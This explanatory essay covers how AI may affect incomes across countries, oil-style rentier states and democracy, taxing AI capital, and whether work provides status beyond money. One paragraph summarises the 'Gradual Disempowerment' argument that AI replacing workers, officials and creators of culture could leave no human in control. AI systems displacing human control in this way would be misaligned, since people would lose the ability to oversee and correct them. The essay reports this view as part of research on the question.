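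The poorest countries have worse prospects. Economists at the International Monetary Fund estimate in *The global impact of AI* (2025) that AI's effect on growth in advanced economies could be more than double that in low-income countries. Tavares and Wingender, writing about the same research, say better preparation and access could narrow the gap but would probably not close it. In *AI and the global productivity divide*, Chaar, Filippucci and colleagues say poorer countries gain less partly because they have few of the knowledge-intensive services in which AI helps most.

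A country that does not adopt AI could still gain from cheaper imports, much as African phone buyers gained from factories elsewhere, but Filippucci and colleagues estimate that the gain would be small. They took one country at a time and assumed that it alone did not adopt AI. Under this assumption, the typical OECD country gains only about 0.03 points a year. Its imports become cheaper, but its exporters must also cut their prices or lose customers to foreign firms that use AI. A country has to pay for its imports by selling something, which limits how far Cowen's consumer gains can make up for lost industry.

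### When the winners live in another country

Korinek and Stiglitz work out how a whole country can end up poorer. Like their 2017 model of a single economy, their 2021 model has workers who lose while total output rises, but now many of the losers live in a country that owns no capital and exports the products of its labour. World output is

Y = K^α L^(1−α)

where K is capital, L is labour and α is the share of income that goes to capital. Automation raises α because machines take over some of the tasks.

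If the world has 200 units of capital and 100 units of labour, with 40 of the labour units in the poor country, a rise in α from one third to one half increases world output from 126 to 141. But the poor country's income falls 16%, from 33.6 to 28.3, because each unit of its labour now buys less on the world market. Economists call this a worsening of its terms of trade, the price of what a country sells relative to what it buys.

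As in the 2017 model, further investment can raise wages again, but scarce land or natural resources may prevent this.

A government could tax the winners within its own country to compensate the losers, but no government can do that across borders. Korinek and Stiglitz share Cowen's doubt that rich countries would volunteer to compensate losers abroad, and they would welcome advocates of a universal basic income who took "universal" to include everyone in the world.

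They recommend that poorer countries replace the single strategy of exporting manufactures with several smaller ones. AI could advise farmers on crops, soil and weather, and online platforms could help them avoid middlemen who take much of the profit. Countries could also sell tourism and medical care to foreigners, and employ more people in health and education at home. When choosing foreign technology, they could favour kinds that use workers.

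These ideas are sensible, but few of them bring in foreign currency as factories did. Nurses and teachers don't, and Korinek and Stiglitz admit that services a firm can outsource may also be easier to automate.

### AI as an import

A country that uses AI but doesn't make it also has to pay foreign suppliers. Athey and Scott Morton model a small economy that imports all its AI and has two sectors, neither of which exports. One sector adopts AI and stops employing unskilled workers. Those workers move to the other sector, where their wages fall because each extra worker adds less output than the last.

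Athey and Scott Morton show that a monopolist that raises its AI fees can do a "double harm" to the workers AI has displaced. A higher price for a machine normally helps the people it replaces, since employers hire some of them back. But when adoption is all or nothing and the fees rise only a little, firms keep using AI and charge their customers more, so the displaced workers don't get their jobs back and also pay higher prices.

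A hypothetical worker spends half of a $100 wage on goods from the AI sector. AI pushes the wage down to $80 and makes those goods 20% cheaper, so the wage buys what about $89 bought before. The monopolist then raises its fees until the goods are only 5% cheaper than they were originally. The $80 wage then buys what $82 bought before AI.

The monopolist can raise its fees only until firms would do better to go back to workers, and that limit is lower now that displaced workers are cheaper to hire. The monopolist can charge firms a fixed fee for access and another fee for use, so if a government capped only one, the other would probably rise. Both fees go abroad, and the country as a whole may end up poorer than it was without AI.

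The second harm depends on market power, and competition is still making AI of a given quality cheaper each year. The first harm can happen even if AI is cheap. It also casts doubt on Cowen's hope for manual workers whose jobs can't be moved abroad, such as janitors, because people who have lost other jobs can apply for the same work.

### Land, energy and good government

Cowen expects energy, and possibly land, to become the limits on production. If so, they would also determine which economies do well, and education might bring very low returns. He also considers the possibility that institutions such as secure property rights will be the scarce input instead, which would favour well-governed places like Singapore.

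In 2021 Korinek and Stiglitz expected almost the opposite for natural resources. They thought AI would probably reduce energy demand on balance, which could leave oil exporters with less income and the same problems as before. So far, data centres have raised electricity demand, which fits Cowen's guess better but doesn't necessarily help oil exporters.

The location of data centres only partly supports Cowen's guess. The International Energy Agency estimated that the United States accounted for about 45% of data centres' electricity use worldwide in 2024, China for 25% and Europe for 15%. The United States and China have plenty of land and energy, but so do Canada and Brazil, which have far fewer data centres. The two leaders also have the largest AI companies and the money to build data centres.

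Good government did not make up for Singapore's shortage of land and electricity. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 because they used so much of both, and allowed only limited building from 2022. Many developers went to Johor, just across the border in Malaysia.

Hosting a data centre also brings a country limited benefits. It needs few staff once it is running, and if foreigners own the chips and the AI models, the host earns mainly from land, electricity and taxes. Switzerland and Luxembourg have little land, yet Filippucci and colleagues put them near the top for projected gains from AI because they have industries, such as finance, that can use it. But these projections cover ten years in which people keep their jobs, while Cowen was thinking of a time when labour hardly matters. Land and electricity might be worth much more then, but a host could charge a high price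 only if developers had nowhere else to go. When Singapore stopped approving data centres, developers could still build in Johor, in neighbouring Malaysia.

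## Redistributing income and status

If land and energy become the main sources of income, whoever controls them may control the government too. Cowen imagines how that might look using Brunei and Qatar, monarchies rich in oil and gas where citizens get a lot of money from the state and foreigners do much of the work. He writes that, to an economist, relying on foreign workers is "not so different from relying on robots".

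### How a state can do without its citizens

When nearly everything a country produces passes through the state, its rulers can pay off potential opponents before they organise. Suppose a state pays $50,000 a year to each of a million citizens. Doubling the payment to the 20,000 people most likely to organise an opposition would cost another $1 billion a year, or 2% of the original total. The state can also threaten to stop paying, which is a serious threat to anyone without another income.

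Most governments depend on their citizens' earnings. If half the workforce goes on strike, income tax revenue falls by about half. A rentier state, which gets most of its income from a resource such as oil, loses almost no revenue when citizens outside that industry stop working. Cowen thinks such countries don't develop the large middle class that partly controls governments in the West. Their rulers spend some of the money on the citizens but also use it for their own religious or ideological ends. Neither monarchy seems to be moving toward democracy.

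Cowen doesn't think an automated economy would resemble Norway, an oil-rich democracy. Without oil, Norway would still be about as rich as Sweden or Denmark, whereas Brunei and Qatar would probably be much poorer. Norwegians can therefore earn a good living without relying on the state for it. Another common explanation for why Norway stayed democratic is that it already had a stable democracy and a capable civil service when it found oil.

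The two explanations lead to different forecasts for a country like the United States. If Norway's institutions protected it, American institutions might also survive AI. But if Norwegians were safe because they could live well without oil, Americans would lose that protection once AI did most of the work.

### The evidence on oil and democracy

Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, describe hundreds of books and articles on whether oil harms the countries that have it, and call Michael Ross's 2001 study a landmark. Ross found that, across 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, those relying more on oil exports were less democratic, even after he allowed for income. He suggested that low taxes and generous spending reduce political demands, that oil money pays for repression, and that fewer people move into the kinds of jobs that help democratic movements grow. The first and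 third explanations are close to Cowen's argument.

Comparisons between countries can mislead, because oil states may have been undemocratic to begin with. Brunei and Qatar had hereditary rulers before they had oil. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) instead followed countries over time, with data going back to 1800, and found no pattern of countries becoming less democratic as they relied more on resources. Some of their estimates even suggested the opposite. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that foreign companies had kept much of the oil money until governments took over the industry in the 1970s. They found that since then, oil has made dictatorships less likely to become democracies.

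The evidence that oil brings down established democracies is weaker, so this research supports Cowen's view of Qatar better than it supports a forecast that AI would end democracy in America.

### How AI income differs from oil income

As long as competition lasts, AI developers are less like oil monarchies than Cowen's comparison suggests. An oil field can stay valuable while its owner does very little, but an AI model loses much of its value as competitors release better or cheaper ones, so its owner has to keep investing. AI profits also go to private companies first, and governments have to tax them. Owners of scarce land or electricity would be more like oil field owners.

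Other differences make AI more dangerous than oil. Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that once AI replaces workers, governments and companies will have little financial reason to invest in people, because an educated population will no longer bring in more tax or profit. Rulers of oil states have a reason to develop other industries because oil eventually runs out, whereas AI doesn't run out. Oil states also still need people as soldiers, police and officials, but AI could take over those jobs too.

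Drago and Laine worry that rulers may not even bother to buy people off. They cite Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which each received a little over $8,000 a year per person in resource income between 1995 and 2014. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog argue that autocrats share the money when they fear a revolt. Rulers with autonomous weapons and very good surveillance might not fear one.

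One reader of *The Intelligence Curse* objected that it seems to assume AI can do every job yet isn't dangerous. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues drop the assumption that people stay in charge. They argue that economies, cultures and governments have served people partly because they needed people to take part. If AI gradually replaces workers, officials and even the creators of culture, people could lose influence over all three without any AI seizing power. Losses in one area would speed up losses in another, for example if AI companies used their wealth to change the law. Kulveit and colleagues think that eventually no human may be in control, whereas in Cowen's example a royal family ends up in control.

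Both of these 2025 arguments rely heavily on incentives, which don't explain everything governments do. Democracies support people with severe disabilities who will never pay much tax, because voters and politicians think they should. The main question is whether voters can keep enforcing such choices when the state no longer needs their work.

### Taxing the owners of scarce resources

The land tax that Korinek and Stiglitz recommend may never pass, even if it is good economics, because landowners can lobby against it. If the tax would cost them $33 billion, they gain by spending any smaller sum to stop it. The workers who would receive the money have as much at stake in total, but each has only a little to gain and may leave the campaigning to others.

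Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, acknowledge that governments tax such resources much less than theory recommends, partly for political reasons. They suggest changing the tax system in two stages. In the first, as wages shrink as a source of revenue, governments would rely mainly on taxing consumption. A 50% consumption tax means that $150 buys what $100 bought before, so it reduces what people can buy by as much as a one-third tax on their wages and existing wealth.

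In the second stage, AI systems use most resources for purposes other than human consumption, or their owners reinvest nearly everything. A consumption tax then raises little, so Korinek and Lockwood propose an annual tax on AI capital. They compare this to harvesting a growing tree, since taking more now leaves less to grow. In their simplest model, the best tax rate is

τ = 1 − β

where β is the weight people give to well-being next year relative to this year. If β is 0.96, the rate is 4%. Under different assumptions about how people value consumption over time, it rises to about 11%.

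Suppose AI capital starts at 100 and grows by 20% a year before tax. A 4% tax on the capital at the end of each year gives people 4.8 in the first year, and an 11% tax gives them 13.2. Twenty years later, the lower tax brings in about 81 and the higher one about 49, because the lower tax has left more capital to grow.

The model assumes that a government acting in people's interests sets the rate and that the AI's owners pay it. Cowen's argument gives reason to doubt this. Korinek and Lockwood also discuss acquiring shares in AI companies early, either through a public fund or by giving shares to individuals. Either way, the shares would pay little if AI disappointed and a lot if it took over the economy. A public fund would give the government control over more income, whereas officials couldn't as easily cut off the income from shares that people owned themselves.

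Betsey Stevenson, a labour economist at the University of Michigan, has proposed taxing the use of data and the rents of very profitable AI firms to pay everyone a regular dividend. The university's Ford School compares the dividend to Alaska's annual payments from oil revenue. If the law guarantees everyone the same payment, rulers can't easily use it to reward their friends.

### Why money may not provide status

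Even people with a fair and secure income might lack a respected place in society. Cowen suggests that rich societies may need to redistribute status too, including the sense of having a meaningful job. His evidence is thin. He writes that it is "not obvious to all outside observers" that people in Brunei and Qatar are happy and fulfilled. He also notes that in the 2016 election Donald Trump talked more about jobs and Hillary Clinton more about redistribution, and that Trump's message seemed to work better. But Clinton won more votes nationally, and many other things influenced the result.

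Still, there are good reasons to doubt that cash provides status. If everyone gets the same payment, it doesn't distinguish anyone, and if only poor people get it, it may mark them as failures. A wage also shows that somebody values what a person does, which a grant usually doesn't.

Governments could create jobs instead, but Cowen warns that obvious make-work may lower people's status. If everyone knows a job exists only to keep someone busy, they will conclude that nobody needs that person's work. Most of Qatar's working citizens already have public-sector jobs, so government employment alone does not settle Cowen's doubts.

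Rank is also harder to redistribute than money, because it can't rise for everyone. If someone moves from 60th to 20th in a group of 100, 40 other people each drop a place. Redistributing rank therefore can't be a Pareto improvement, whereas economic growth can make everyone richer.

Esteem can be spread more widely if people care about different things. If 100 people are ranked in ten separate pursuits instead of one, as many as ten can be at the top. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick similarly argued that people's self-esteem would differ less if they didn't all judge themselves by the same standards. Having more pursuits helps less if everyone agrees that some matter much more than others. People can still earn esteem for things AI does better, as chess champions do even though they would lose to a computer.

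### Paid work compared with equal cash

In *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022) tested whether a job benefits people beyond the money it pays. Their experiment involved 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, who had no legal right to work there. They randomly assigned each block of the camp to one of three groups for eight weeks.

| Group | Participants | Weekly pay | Task | Gain in well-being over the control group |
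|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 165 | 50 taka ($0.60) | Short weekly survey | – |
| Cash | 165 | 450 taka ($5.30) | Same survey | 0.06, not statistically significant |
| Work | 415 | 450 taka on average | Same survey, plus about three days of work | 0.21 |

The workers walked around their block four times a day and recorded what their neighbours were doing, which took about two and a half hours. The well-being index combined measures such as depression, stress and self-worth. People in the work group were 10 percentage points less likely to be depressed than those in the control group. They also did better on memory and arithmetic tests, so the gains probably didn't come only from people telling the researchers what they wanted to hear.

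Hussam and colleagues report that, at the end, 66% of the workers were willing to give up a cash payment to keep working temporarily for free.

The researchers also asked people to rank themselves against the most valued member of their family. Work raised this ranking, while cash alone seemed to lower it slightly. Men accounted for most of this difference between work and cash. Women felt more valued in their families with either one, but men ranked themselves higher with work and lower with cash. Work had little effect on how people saw their standing in the wider community once the researchers allowed for their standing in the family.

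This supports Cowen's claim that money can't replace everything a job provides, but it doesn't show that make-work is useless. The researchers invented the task, and it still helped. They told workers that aid organisations would use the information to improve services, so the job had a believable purpose. They didn't test a job that workers knew was pointless.

They also didn't test an organised but unpaid activity, such as volunteering or a class. Some of the benefit may come from having something useful to do and someone who expects it done, whether or not it is paid. Only 11% of participants had worked in the previous month, and the job was short, part-time and fairly pleasant, so the results may not apply to people in a rich country who have lost a career.

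### Subsidised jobs or other sources of purpose

Korinek and Stiglitz argue that if work provides meaning as well as money, governments should subsidise jobs instead of simply handing out cash. Later research that Korinek and Lockwood cite narrows the case for such subsidies to situations where work has benefits that people don't properly take into account when deciding whether to work. Most of the refugees seem to have understood the benefits, since they were willing to work for nothing. They needed job offers more than they needed a subsidy for accepting them.

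Another of Korinek and Stiglitz's suggestions better addresses Cowen's worry about make-work. Governments help decide how much society values teaching, healthcare and other public services. They could create more of these jobs and raise their pay, which would also make the jobs more respected and push up wages elsewhere. Children and patients need this work, so it wouldn't be make-work, at least until machines could do it equally well.

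Korinek and Stiglitz also admit that people may not need a job to find meaning, since many retired people live meaningful lives without one. Stevenson, in *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World*, develops this more hopeful view. She points out that people in richer countries are more satisfied with their lives but aren't more likely to find them meaningful. In a survey in Japan, people who more often volunteered and took part in their communities had a stronger sense of purpose. Researchers have also found that lower-income workers gain a sense of purpose when they retire.

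Stevenson's main historical example is housework. Women who had few chances to do paid work found purpose in their families, communities and skills at home. Then washing machines and vacuum cleaners made much of their labour unnecessary. At first, people mostly raised their standards of cleanliness and cooking, and in 1965 American mothers still did 32 hours of housework a week. Many women felt that this work had lost its point, a feeling Betty Friedan called "the problem that has no name" in 1963.

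The example only partly supports Stevenson. Some women found new purpose in education and civic life, but many moved into paid work. The share of women in the labour force rose from less than a third to 60% by the end of the century. People whose jobs disappear because AI can do nearly everything may not have other paid work to move into.

Stevenson wants society to give more recognition to parents, carers, mentors and volunteers. Marinescu, in *Comments on Betsey Stevenson's article*, agrees that people can find meaning without a job but thinks meaning will be harder to replace than income. A government can quickly send everyone money, but it can't make people respect each other. Wages also encourage people to work, while nothing similar encourages them to find a purpose.

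### Care work, women and unskilled men

Cowen also speculates that the right kind of redistribution may differ between women and men. As the population ages, he expects women to bear more of the burden of caring for their parents. Money may help, but he thinks the main problem may be stress, and that a change in social norms could do more than sending checks. He doesn't say what the new norms would be, though an obvious one would be sharing the care more equally with brothers and husbands.

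Cowen also suggests that women may on average be better at caring for the elderly, and that the growth of service jobs may favour women over unskilled men. He offers no data for either claim. Even if women do better in care jobs today, this may be partly because they have had more practice and feel more welcome in the work. Better pay and more respect could attract more men.

Other work gives some support to the worry about men. Stevenson argues that many men lost a source of identity when physical labour became less valuable and women entered jobs that had excluded them. The refugee experiment also suggests that cash can make men feel less valued at home, though it took place in a socially conservative community where men were expected to provide. But if much of the problem comes from the expectation that men provide, giving them special jobs could help preserve it. Respecting men who care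 for children or parents would give them another way to be useful, and would relieve women of some of that work.
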